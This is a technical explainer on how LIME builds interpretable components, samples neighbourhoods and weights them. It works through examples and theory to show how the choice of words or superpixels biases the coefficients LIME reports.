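# How LIME samples from interpretable components, and how the choice of components biases its explanations

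## What is LIME, and what is an interpretable component?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It divides the model's input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of a photograph. It then switches off random subsets of those parts, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple model to the results. The result is a short list of parts, each with a positive or negative number for its influence on the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

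Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to detect models that do well on test data for reasons that don't hold on other data. One of their examples was a classifier that sorted newsgroup documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out documents. For one document, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out accuracy didn't reveal this problem, but a classifier of this kind reached only 57.3% accuracy on a new set of web pages about the two subjects.

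The model being explained is called the black box and is written $f$. LIME sends it inputs and collects its outputs without using its internals, so the method works on a neural network as easily as on a decision tree.

### A four-word review

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives the film review "slow but gripping thriller" a 0.60 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.30 without "gripping", 0.85 without "slow", 0.55 without "thriller", and 0.60 without "but". If these effects add up when several words are removed at once, LIME's explanation would be +0.30 for "gripping", −0.25 for "slow", +0.05 for "thriller", and 0 for "but".

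LIME uses two descriptions of this review. The first is the original input, $x$, the list of $d$ numbers that the black box takes in. These numbers may mean nothing to a reader. Many text classifiers, for example, use word embeddings, which represent words as long lists of numbers, and no single number corresponds to anything a person could name. The second description, $x'$, is a vector of ones and zeros with one entry for each part of the input that LIME can switch on or off. Here it has four entries, one per word, and the unaltered review is $x' = (1,1,1,1)$.

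Each such part is an interpretable component. The component space is the set of all on/off vectors over the chosen components, so four words give $2^4 = 16$ vectors. The vector $z' = (1,1,0,1)$ stands for the review with its third word off, "slow but thriller". LIME has to turn this vector back into text, $z$, before the black box can score it.

The simple model that LIME fits is the surrogate, $g$. It takes only on/off vectors as input. For the review it is

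$$g(z') = 0.50 - 0.25\,z'_{\text{slow}} + 0\,z'_{\text{but}} + 0.30\,z'_{\text{gripping}} + 0.05\,z'_{\text{thriller}}$$

which gives 0.60 when every word is on and 0.30 when "gripping" is off, as the classifier does. The numbers in front of the words are the coefficients that LIME reports as importance.

The explanation is readable because $g$ takes the on/off vector as input instead of the raw input. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) whose input was the average of a review's word embeddings. The forest had no feature for any particular word, but LIME could still explain it in terms of individual words, because it can delete a word from the text before the embeddings are computed. However, $g$ cannot use any property of the input that the on/off vector leaves out.

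### The objective

LIME chooses the surrogate by solving

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\xi(x)$ is the explanation and $G$ is the family of surrogates that the user allows. Ribeiro and colleagues mention decision trees and rule lists as candidates but use linear models throughout their experiments.

The first term measures disagreement between surrogate and black box:

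$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The sum runs over the altered copies of the input. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the black box's output and the surrogate's, then multiplies the result by a proximity weight $\pi_x(z)$, which is larger for copies closer to the original. The classifier returns 0.30 for "slow but thriller", so a surrogate that gave 0.40 would add $0.10^2 = 0.01$ times that copy's weight to the sum.

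The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. In the 2016 paper it sets a hard cap by being zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ components and infinite otherwise. With $K = 2$, the explanation of the review could keep "gripping" and "slow" but would have to drop the other two components. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 for their image example and to 6 in a test where people compared two classifiers. Finding the best $K$ components exactly is intractable, so LIME selects $K$ components with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the surrogate on those components by ordinary least squares.

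When the disagreement is small, the surrogate has high local fidelity, meaning it closely matches the black box on the altered copies of this one input. It may be badly wrong about other inputs, since LIME is designed only for local fidelity. Researchers often report local fidelity as $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 when the surrogate does no better than a constant.

The minimisation is only over $g$. The components determine what $g$ can take as input and which altered copies are available for the comparison, but the formula does not search over sets of components or penalise a bad one. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for images, a different segmentation gives the on/off vector different coordinates, so LIME solves a different problem.

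In an early test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each prediction depended on at most ten known words, then checked how many of those words LIME recovered. It recovered more than 90% on average for both kinds of model on both datasets. This is good evidence for LIME's sampling and fitting, but the test was unlikely to reveal faults caused by a mismatch between the classifiers' features and LIME's components, because both were individual words.

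### Where the components come from

For text, the usual component is a word. For images, it is a superpixel, a connected patch of similar pixels. For tables, it is the category a row belongs to or the range its number falls in, so 70 might become "between 40 and 80".

Someone has to choose these components before LIME makes its first query, often whoever wrote the software's defaults. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME's text explainer, splits text at characters other than letters, digits and underscores, which turns "don't" into two components, "don" and "t". For images, *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes LIME's use of quick shift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position, and offers an alternative in which the user outlines a region, such as a skin lesion, by hand. For tables, the LIME package's documentation gives quartiles as the default, which split each numerical column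 into four ranges with about a quarter of the training data in each. A programmer can set other boundaries with a custom binning rule.

None of these defaults uses the black box's output, so two unrelated classifiers applied to the same photograph get the same superpixels.

Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) argue in *bLIMEy* that LIME is best understood as three separable modules, which define the components, draw the samples, and fit the surrogate, and that users should choose each deliberately. The first module has had the least attention. Sokol and Flach (2024) complain in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* that researchers commonly take the components as given or reuse those proposed in an earlier paper. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), work has concentrated mainly on the choice of surrogate.

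The terminology varies. Sokol and Flach call the whole scheme of on/off vectors an "interpretable representation", and other authors call the individual entries "interpretable features". An interpretable component is also called an "interpretable artefact", in the older sense of something made rather than an error, because someone divided the input this way to help a reader. The literature also uses "artefact" for several other things. Ribeiro and colleagues use "artifacts" for the text or pictures that an explainer shows to its user and, elsewhere in the same paper, for quirks of data collection. *XAI-Arena* (2026) applies the word to finished explanations. Sokol and Flach use it for the unwanted edges that appear in an image when neighbouring patches are painted over in different colours.

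### Sampling noise and component bias

A photograph with 70 superpixels has $2^{70}$ on/off vectors, far too many to query, so LIME draws a random sample. Each run draws a different sample and returns somewhat different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the proximity weights made their method "fairly robust" to this sampling noise. Later work has been less reassuring, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists run-to-run instability among LIME's limitations.

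In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on the same input and recorded which three features ranked highest each time. On synthetic data with eight features, the top three changed between runs. On one newsgroup document, they were always "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The amount of noise therefore depends a good deal on the case. Zhang and colleagues also list two other sources of uncertainty: the settings for sample size and proximity, and differences in how plausible the explanations look from one input to the next. They do not list the choice of components.

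More samples reduce sampling noise. They do nothing about component bias, the distortion that comes from the components themselves or from whatever replaces a component that is off. The four-word review is small enough to show this with no randomness at all. Suppose the software had cut it into two components, "slow but gripping" and "thriller". There are now only four on/off vectors, and LIME can query every one of them:

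| "slow but gripping" | "thriller" | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.60 |
| on | off | 0.55 |
| off | on | 0.55 |
| off | off | 0.50 |

The surrogate $0.50 + 0.05\,z'_1 + 0.05\,z'_2$ fits all four rows exactly, so its local fidelity is perfect and every run gives the same answer. It gives the phrase "slow but gripping" the same weight as the word "thriller", even though the phrase contains the two words with by far the largest effects, because those effects nearly cancel. Both coefficients are correct for these two components, but they are a poor guide to how the classifier treats the review. More sampling cannot improve them, because two components allow only four distinct queries.

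Let $P$ be a partition (one way of dividing the input into components) together with its replacement values, let $\hat\beta_N(P)$ be the coefficients from $N$ samples, and let $\beta(P)$ be the values they converge to as $N$ grows. Sampling noise is the difference $\hat\beta_N(P) - \beta(P)$. Component bias is anything misleading about $\beta(P)$ that results from $P$. It is harder to identify because all coefficients depend on a choice of components, which leaves no neutral set to compare with $\beta(P)$. Identifying it requires comparing partitions or knowing something about the black box from another source.

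An error that persists with more sampling can also come from the surrogate. A linear surrogate cannot reproduce a black box in which one word reverses the effect of another, however well the words are chosen. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) also document, in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, that LIME's surrogate systematically fails to match the black box's output even at the original input, because the objective does not require it to. Knab and colleagues group over-simple surrogates and inadequate features together as causes of low fidelity. But these problems need different fixes, and the two-component review shows that bad components need not lower fidelity.

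Telnoff and colleagues explained a neural network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and budgets, and measured how well repeated runs agreed and how well the surrogate fitted. Sixteen equal rectangles that ignored what was printed on the page gave the most repeatable explanations of any partition they tried, with an average rank correlation of 0.975 between runs, but the surrogate's $R^2$ was only 0.508. Repeatability is therefore weak evidence that the components or the surrogate are good.

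The same study found what looks like component bias in practice. Many of the pages carry an identification code that reveals their type, and earlier researchers had found that classifiers lose substantial accuracy when the codes are covered. In a sample of 60 pages, with each block of text as its own component, LIME ranked the code first on 15. With ordinary superpixels, the code's region ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merge the small code with the blank paper around it. Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the difference, since rankings from repeated superpixel runs correlated at only 0.79. But when a superpixel contains both code and background, every sample shows or hides them together, so a longer run cannot separate their effects.

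## How does LIME generate a neighbourhood from the components?

For text and images, LIME needs no data except the input it is explaining. It builds a small dataset in which each row is a neighbourhood sample, a copy of the input with some components switched off. In seven steps, LIME builds the components, draws on/off vectors, turns each vector back into a real input, queries the black box, weights each sample, selects up to $K$ components, and fits the surrogate. The example below follows the review "slow but gripping thriller" through all seven steps, using the default text settings in the public LIME code.

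### One review, step by step

The code splits the review into words and gives each distinct word one component. Matching is case-sensitive, so "Slow" and "slow" would be two components. For a photograph, the code uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the image into superpixels, which are the components. It gives the algorithm a new random seed on each run unless the user fixes one, so the components may differ a little between runs.

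LIME then draws 5,000 on/off vectors. The first is always $(1,1,1,1)$, the unaltered review. For each of the other 4,999, the code picks a whole number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and switches off that many words at random. The samples therefore split about equally between losing one, two, three and all four words. Each of the four possible reviews with one word missing appears about 312 times, but the empty review appears about 1,250 times because it is the only possible result of removing all four words.

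To turn a vector back into text, the code deletes the words whose entry is 0 and keeps the spaces and punctuation around them. The vector $(1,1,0,1)$ becomes "slow but  thriller", with a double space before "thriller". A classifier that counts words will ignore the extra space, but one that uses characters as features might not.

The code sends all 5,000 texts to the classifier, even though only 16 are distinct. The running time depends mainly on these queries. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining each prediction of Inception, an image-recognition network, took around ten minutes.

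Each sample then gets a proximity weight that depends on the share of components that are off. These are five of the 16 possible rows, assuming as before that the effects of the words add up:

| On/off vector | Text | Classifier's output | Share off | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | slow but gripping thriller | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (1,1,0,1) | slow but thriller | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| (0,1,1,0) | but gripping | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
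| (1,0,0,0) | slow | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| (0,0,0,0) | no words | 0.50 | 1 | 0.0003 |

The weights make the 1,250 empty reviews almost irrelevant. Samples with one word removed make up a quarter of the draws but account for about 58% of the total weight.

Suppose the user asks for an explanation with $K = 2$ components. The code fits a surrogate to each word alone and keeps the word with the best fit, "gripping", which has an $R^2$ of 0.62 on the weighted samples, compared with 0.54 for "slow". It then tries adding each of the remaining words, and "slow" raises $R^2$ to 0.99. This procedure is called forward selection, and the code uses it by default when $K$ is 6 or less. For larger $K$, the code fits all the components at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients in absolute value. It uses Lasso, the method in the 2016 paper, only on request. The default $K$ is 10 for text and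 100,000 for images, which in practice keeps every superpixel.

The final step fits the surrogate to the selected words and gives coefficients of about +0.29 for "gripping" and −0.26 for "slow". With all four words in the surrogate, they would be +0.30 and −0.25. The difference comes from dropping "thriller". In the weighted samples, a review without "thriller" is somewhat more likely to have kept the other words, so the surrogate attributes part of the effect of "thriller" to them.

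The code also uses ridge regression for this last fit (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), whereas the paper uses ordinary least squares. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) treats the penalty as negligible because the squared errors of 5,000 samples far outweigh it when the document has only a few dozen distinct words. That seems right for the review, where the penalty changes each coefficient by less than 0.001 when all four words are in the surrogate.

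### Different draws for text and images

The 2016 paper describes one sampling rule for every kind of input. LIME draws a number uniformly at random, then draws that many of the components present in the input to keep in the sample. The text code works the same way, except that it draws the number of words to delete instead of the number to keep. This makes little practical difference, because in both versions a sample is as likely to lose most of its words as to lose a few.

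Mardaoui and Garreau's description of how LIME samples text agrees with the public code. For a document with $d$ distinct words, LIME picks a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, then a random set of $s$ distinct words, and removes every occurrence of each. One of the package's tests uses the string "Please, take your time. Please", which has five words but only four components, and removing the "Please" component deletes both copies.

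A user can instead make each position in the text its own component. The two copies of "Please" could then get different coefficients. In this mode the code replaces each removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ", so the remaining words keep their positions. The code's documentation recommends this mode only for classifiers that use word order or when the components are single characters. Most current language models use word order, so the default may suit them poorly.

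Unlike the rule in the LIME paper, the image code flips a fair coin for each superpixel to decide whether to turn it off. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) also describes this procedure. The code draws 1,000 samples by default. For a photograph with 72 superpixels, like one illustrated in that 2021 paper, the number of superpixels off follows a binomial distribution with mean 36 and standard deviation $\sqrt{72 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 4.2$, so nearly every sample has between 22 and 50 off.

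For 72 components, the text and image rules give very different neighbourhoods:

| Number of components off | Text rule | Image rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer (under 10%) | 9.7% of samples | about 1 sample in 3 trillion |
| 22 to 50 | 40% | 99.9% |
| All 72 | 1.4% | effectively never |

LIME generates roughly 490 samples with at most seven words missing for a document with 72 distinct words. For a photograph with 72 superpixels, the only sample with at most seven superpixels missing is the original, which the code inserts as the first row. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a drawing in which samples lie both close to the input and far from it, but for an ordinary photograph under the default settings, all the other samples are far from the original.

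The coin flips make the superpixels' effects easier to separate, because each superpixel is on in about half of the samples, independently of the others. But the samples are pictures with about half of their patches replaced, so the explanation mostly describes how the black box behaves on such pictures.

### The proximity weight

LIME relies on the proximity weight to make up for distant samples. The default for text and images uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. LIME measures it between the sample's on/off vector $z'$ and the vector of all ones, $\mathbf{1}$, which stands for the original. If $s$ of the $d$ components are off, the two vectors have $d - s$ ones in common, and their lengths are $\sqrt{d-s}$ and $\sqrt{d}$. The cosine is therefore

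$$\frac{z' \cdot \mathbf{1}}{\lVert z' \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{1} \rVert} = \frac{d-s}{\sqrt{d-s}\,\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{1 - t}, \qquad t = \frac{s}{d}$$

and the weight is

$$\pi(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-t}\big)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth, 0.25, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The text code uses a bandwidth of 25 but also multiplies the distance by 100, so the weights are the same. At $t = 0.1$, the distance is $1 - \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.051$, its square is 0.0026, and dividing by 0.125 gives 0.021, so the weight is $e^{-0.021} \approx 0.98$. At $t = 0.5$, the distance is 0.293 and the weight is 0.50. The weight drops to 0.19 at $t = 0.7$ and 0.02 at $t = 0.9$.

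For the 72-superpixel photograph, the weights differ little between most samples. A sample with 22 superpixels off has a weight of 0.80, one with 36 off has 0.50, and one with 50 off has 0.20, but about 70% of the samples have between 32 and 40 off, and their weights all lie between 0.41 and 0.60. The original photograph has a weight of 1, only about twice that of a typical sample, and there are 999 other samples. The weights are more useful for a document with 72 distinct words, where samples missing at most seven words make up about a tenth of the draws but carry about a fifth of the total weight.

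A smaller bandwidth would give the closer samples relatively more weight, but it wouldn't add any. At a bandwidth of 0.1, a picture with 36 of 72 superpixels off has a weight of 0.014, while one with 22 off has a weight of 0.25. The fit then depends mostly on the few samples closest to the original picture, and even those have almost a third of their superpixels off.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The documentation of eli5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, also warns that a neighbourhood of a different size can give "opposite explanations". A change of sign is a serious problem for users because the sign determines whether a word appears as evidence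 for or against the prediction.

### What counts as near

The weight depends only on $t$, so two samples with the same number of components switched off get the same weight, whichever components those are and however much of the input they cover. In "slow, slow but gripping thriller", deleting "slow" removes two of the five words, while deleting "but" removes one. Both deletions switch off one of the four components, so both samples get a weight of 0.87. In a photograph, switching off a superpixel that covers half of the picture gives the same weight as switching off one that covers a few dozen pixels.

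Switching off one component can also change the numbers that represent other components in the black box's input. Mardaoui and Garreau analyse classifiers whose input is a TF-IDF vector, which has one number for each word, larger when the word is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. In the version they study, the vector is rescaled to have length 1. Suppose the four words of the review have equal numbers before the rescaling. Each then enters the classifier as $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.50$. Deleting one word raises each of the other three to $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, and deleting every word except "slow" raises the number for "slow" to 1, twice its value in the original review.

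With LIME's default settings, a "local" sample is therefore one in which few components have changed, even if the input itself has changed a lot. The formula in the 2016 paper is more flexible because it measures the distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $z$, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ordinary straight-line distance for images. By that measure, greying out half of the sky would count as a bigger change than greying out a shirt button. The public code instead compares on/off vectors for both text and images. deel-ai's *LIME*, a separate implementation, lets the user measure similarity in either the original input space or the component space.

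Since the distance is counted in components, a new partition gives a new neighbourhood. If the software cuts the review into "slow but gripping" and "thriller", the text rule picks one or two components to switch off, each with probability one half. Compare what happens to one particular altered text, the review without "thriller":

| | Four one-word components | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct texts LIME can query | 16 | 4 |
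| Chance that a draw gives "slow but gripping" | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Weight of that sample | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Its share of the total weight | 14% | 50% |
| Chance that a draw gives the empty review | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The text and the classifier's output for it are the same in both columns. But with two components, the surrogate depends far more on this text, and texts such as "slow but thriller" never appear.

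The same thing happens with images. Suppose the sky fills half of a photograph and is one of 72 superpixels. Half of the samples have no sky, and a sample that lacks only the sky has a weight above 0.99. A finer segmentation might cut the sky into 36 pieces, for a total of 107 superpixels. The picture without its sky would now have a weight of 0.76, but a sample with no sky would come up only about once in 69 billion draws, because all 36 pieces would have to be removed together. Nearly every sample would show a patchy sky with between a quarter and three quarters of its pieces missing. A black box may well respond differently to a missing sky and a patchy one, so the two explanations could disagree even with unlimited samples, although each would be accurate about its own neighbourhood.

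### Is the neighbourhood local enough?

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that weighting samples is a poor substitute for drawing them in the right place. They studied the tabular version of LIME, which by default samples around the average of the dataset instead of around the row it is explaining. They worry that features with a large effect across the whole dataset hide features that matter only near the input.

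They first trained a random forest on a standard toy dataset with two numerical features, whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They then used LIME to explain three points in different parts of the data, and drew the straight line where each surrogate switched from one class to the other. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in different directions near the three points. The surrogates also agreed with the forest less well inside a small circle around each point than inside a large one, although a local explanation should agree better close to the point.

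Their alternative starts by looking for the nearest place where the black box changes its mind. It searches an expanding sphere around the input until it finds a point of the other class, then draws samples uniformly in a sphere around that point and fits the surrogate to them. They compared this method with default LIME and with a version of LIME whose bandwidth they had reduced and tuned for each dataset. The scores measure how well the surrogate reproduces the black box's classes close to the input, averaged over many inputs:

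| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower bandwidth | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the crescents, the narrower bandwidth closed most of the gap. On the four real datasets it helped only slightly, except on tennis, where it made the results slightly worse. This supports the claim that how the samples are drawn matters more than how they are weighted.

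These experiments used numerical features, so they are only indirect evidence about words and superpixels. The diagnosis probably carries over to images, where the coin flips also place nearly all of the samples far from the input and LIME relies on the weights to compensate. It applies less to text, where about a tenth of the samples have lost at most a tenth of their words. The remedy is harder to transfer, because finding the nearest change of class would mean searching for the smallest set of words or superpixels whose removal flips the prediction. It also somewhat changes what is being explained, because the surrogate then describes the black box at its nearest boundary, which may be some way from the input.

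Samples can be too close to the input to show which words matter. Suppose a review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful", and the classifier stays at 0.99 positive as long as any one of them remains. Samples with a single word missing would give all three words a coefficient of zero. Their effect appears only in samples that remove all three at once. Laugel and colleagues, defending their own method, similarly argue that samples drawn tightly around the input may all belong to one class and so contain no boundary to learn.

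*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) proposes that users vary the size of the neighbourhood and see how the surrogate changes. It rejects the assumption that there is a "right level of locality", and favours surrogates with high coverage, which hold over a wide region. This seems more sensible than looking for a single correct bandwidth, although it takes users more work than reading a list of ten words.

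### Samplers that put locality into the draw

*GLIME* (2023) keeps LIME's general form but builds locality into the sampling distribution instead of the weights. It draws close samples more often, so distant ones no longer need a small weight. The paper mainly argues that this makes explanations more stable, because LIME's small weights shrink the squared-error term in its objective and give the regularisation penalty too much influence. According to the paper's analysis, a version of GLIME that still uses on/off vectors needs significantly fewer samples than LIME to give stable explanations. Other versions replace the on/off draw with continuous changes from a Laplace or uniform distribution, whose width the user sets.

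This argument conflicts with Mardaoui and Garreau's view that the penalty is negligible, but the size of the weights roughly explains the disagreement. For 1,000 samples of a 72-superpixel photograph, the weights add up to about 500 at the default bandwidth, and a ridge penalty of 1 shrinks the coefficients by less than 1%. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the weights add up to only about 24, and the same penalty shrinks the coefficients by about 15%. The penalty therefore matters mainly to someone who narrows the bandwidth to make the explanation more local, and that person has the most to gain from changing how the samples are drawn instead.

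A simpler change is to remove each segment with a probability other than 0.5. visualime, another implementation for images, makes this probability a parameter, with 0.5 as the default. At 0.1, a photograph with 72 segments would lose about 7 of them in a typical sample, and 97% of samples would lose between 2 and 12. These samples are much closer to the original, but each one carries less information, because each segment is removed in only a tenth of them. If the surrogate's errors stayed the same size, LIME would need about 2.8 times as many samples to estimate each coefficient equally well, since the variance of an on/off entry falls from $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The errors may well be smaller near the input, where the model is probably closer to linear, so LIME could need fewer samples than this.

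A biased coin changes how often each altered picture comes up, but it still cannot separate parts of the image that share a superpixel.

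## What does a LIME coefficient measure, and can more samples correct it?

As the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients for an image converge to fixed values, $\beta(P)$, for a given partition $P$. These values include any component bias. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this convergence for any black box with bounded outputs, such as a classifier that returns probabilities. Their proof covers a surrogate that keeps every component and has no ridge penalty, which is close to the public image code's default behavior.

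### A difference between two averages

The limit is simple when a fair coin decides whether each component is on and all samples have equal weight. A component's coefficient is then the black box's mean output with that component on, minus its mean output with that component off:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z'_j = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z'_j = 0\big]$$

Each mean runs over every on/off setting of the other components.

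To derive this, call the two means $m_1$ and $m_0$. The coins are independent, so least squares gives each component the same coefficient that it would get in a regression on that component alone, which is the covariance of $z'_j$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $z'_j$. The component is on half of the time, so the mean of $z'_j f$ is $m_1/2$ and the overall mean output is $(m_1 + m_0)/2$. Therefore

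$$\text{covariance} = \frac{m_1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m_1 + m_0}{2} = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{4}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

and the ratio is $m_1 - m_0$. Garreau and Mardaoui write the same quantity as twice the difference between $m_1$ and the overall mean, and show that LIME's coefficients approach it as the bandwidth grows. Game theorists know it as the Banzhaf value, a player's average effect over all combinations of the other players. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) also obtains Banzhaf values as the exact solution of a linear regression over all subsets.

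For a photograph with 72 superpixels, LIME's default weights lower the average number of superpixels switched off only from 36 to about 35, so the formula is a good approximation. The approximation is less accurate with only a few components.

The formula needs more care for text, because a sample that is missing one word is probably missing others too. Suppose the classifier ignores "but" in the review "slow but gripping thriller". Under the text sampling rule with equal weights, samples that contain "but" still score about 0.01 higher on average than samples that lack it, because they keep more of the other words. The regression estimates the effects of all four words together and correctly gives "but" a coefficient of 0.

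The theorem also implies that if a black box is the sum of two models, its limiting coefficients are the sum of the two models' limiting coefficients. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, for example, so its limiting coefficients are the average of theirs. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove the same property for tabular data and point out that a small change to the black box can therefore cause only a small change in the limiting coefficients. Additivity requires that all the models be explained with the same components and replacement values. It can also fail when LIME keeps only the top $K$ components, because LIME may keep different components for the sum than for each part.

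### One model, three explanations

Consider an invented black box whose input has three parts. Each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is 1 when that part is present and 0 when it is absent:

$$f = 0.2 + 0.5a + 0.3bc$$

The parts $b$ and $c$ raise the output only when both are present, as the words "page" and "turner" might in a book review. Only eight inputs are possible, so LIME could query each one equally often and have no sampling noise.

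Suppose first that each part is its own component. By additivity, LIME's explanation is the sum of the explanations of the three terms. The constant 0.2 contributes nothing. The term $0.5a$ is 0.5 when $a$ is on and 0 when $a$ is off, so $a$ gets a coefficient of 0.5. The term $0.3bc$ averages 0.15 when $b$ is on, because $c$ is on in half of those cases, and 0 when $b$ is off. So $b$ gets 0.15, and by symmetry so does $c$.

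If the software merges $b$ and $c$ into one component, they go on and off together. The output is then always 0.3 higher when the pair is on, and the coefficients are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.3 for the pair.

Merging $a$ and $b$ leaves these four inputs:

| $a$ and $b$ | $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.0 |
| on | off | 0.7 |
| off | on | 0.2 |
| off | off | 0.2 |

The merged component gets $0.85 - 0.20 = 0.65$, and $c$ gets $0.60 - 0.45 = 0.15$.

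The next table compares the three partitions, and its last column repeats the calculation with fair coins and LIME's default proximity weights.

| Components | Coefficients, equal weights | $R^2$, equal weights | Coefficients, default weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0.50, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.50, 0.23, 0.23 |
| $a$, $bc$ | 0.50, 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50, 0.30 |
| $ab$, $c$ | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.80, 0.30 |

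The model is the same in every row, so the differences within a column come entirely from the components. The third explanation is probably the most misleading, because it combines a part that works alone with half of a pair and doesn't show that $c$ has no effect without $b$. The second explanation fits perfectly, but a reader couldn't tell whether the pair's 0.30 comes from $b$, from $c$, or from the two together. $R^2$ is a poor guide here because it is lowest for the only partition that separates all three parts.

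With equal weights, the coefficient of a merged pair is exactly the sum of the two separate coefficients for any black box, but this may not hold for larger groups. If the output for the review with "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful" falls from 0.99 to 0.50 only when all three words are gone, each word matters only when the other two are off. That happens a quarter of the time, so each word gets $0.49/4 \approx 0.12$. The three coefficients add up to 0.37, but a single component containing all three words would get 0.49. Garreau and Mardaoui find a similar dilution when a segmentation splits a shape across several superpixels.

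The default weights raise the coefficients of $b$ and $c$ from 0.15 to 0.23 because they give more weight to samples with most components on, where $b$ and $c$ are usually both on. Changing the weighting therefore changes the coefficients but doesn't make the three explanations agree.

### How many samples are enough?

Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem comes with a sample size. For a black box whose output never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the coefficients are within $\epsilon$ of their limit with probability at least $1 - \eta$ if

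$$n \geq \frac{2^{21}\, d^7 \max(M, M^2)\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the bandwidth. (The full statement has a second condition, which is much weaker in the example below.) Doubling the number of superpixels multiplies the bound by more than $2^7 = 128$. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential factor is $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$.

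For a photograph with 72 superpixels, this bound requires about $10^{50}$ samples to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Only $2^{72} \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$ distinct altered pictures exist, and querying the model on each one once would give the limit exactly. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence but doesn't help in choosing a sample size.

The large exponential comes from a loose lower bound in the proof. Garreau and Mardaoui bound the weight of every sample from below by the weight of a picture with all its superpixels off. At the default bandwidth, that weight is 0.0003, while a typical sample has a weight of about 0.5. They call their control of the error "quite poor" for many superpixels or a small bandwidth, and they see little hope of getting a much better rate with the same method of proof.

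The standard error gives a more useful estimate. With fair coins and roughly equal weights, a coefficient's standard error is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the default 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.006, which is small enough to identify a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.2. But two superpixels with limiting coefficients of 0.020 and 0.015 would be ranked in the wrong order in nearly three runs out of ten. Reducing this to about 2% would take about 12,800 samples. A photograph may have dozens of superpixels with small, similar coefficients, so the lower part of a ranking can change a lot between runs even when every coefficient is accurate to within a percentage point or two.

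### What repeated runs have shown

Zhang and colleagues saw LIME's top three features change between runs on synthetic data. A decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determined the class. LIME mostly chose the features that the tree used to divide the data, and in several regions it missed the ones that determined the class there. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth of its default in one region, LIME recovered the right three features. More samples at the original spread would probably not have helped, because LIME was approximating the model over too wide a neighbourhood.

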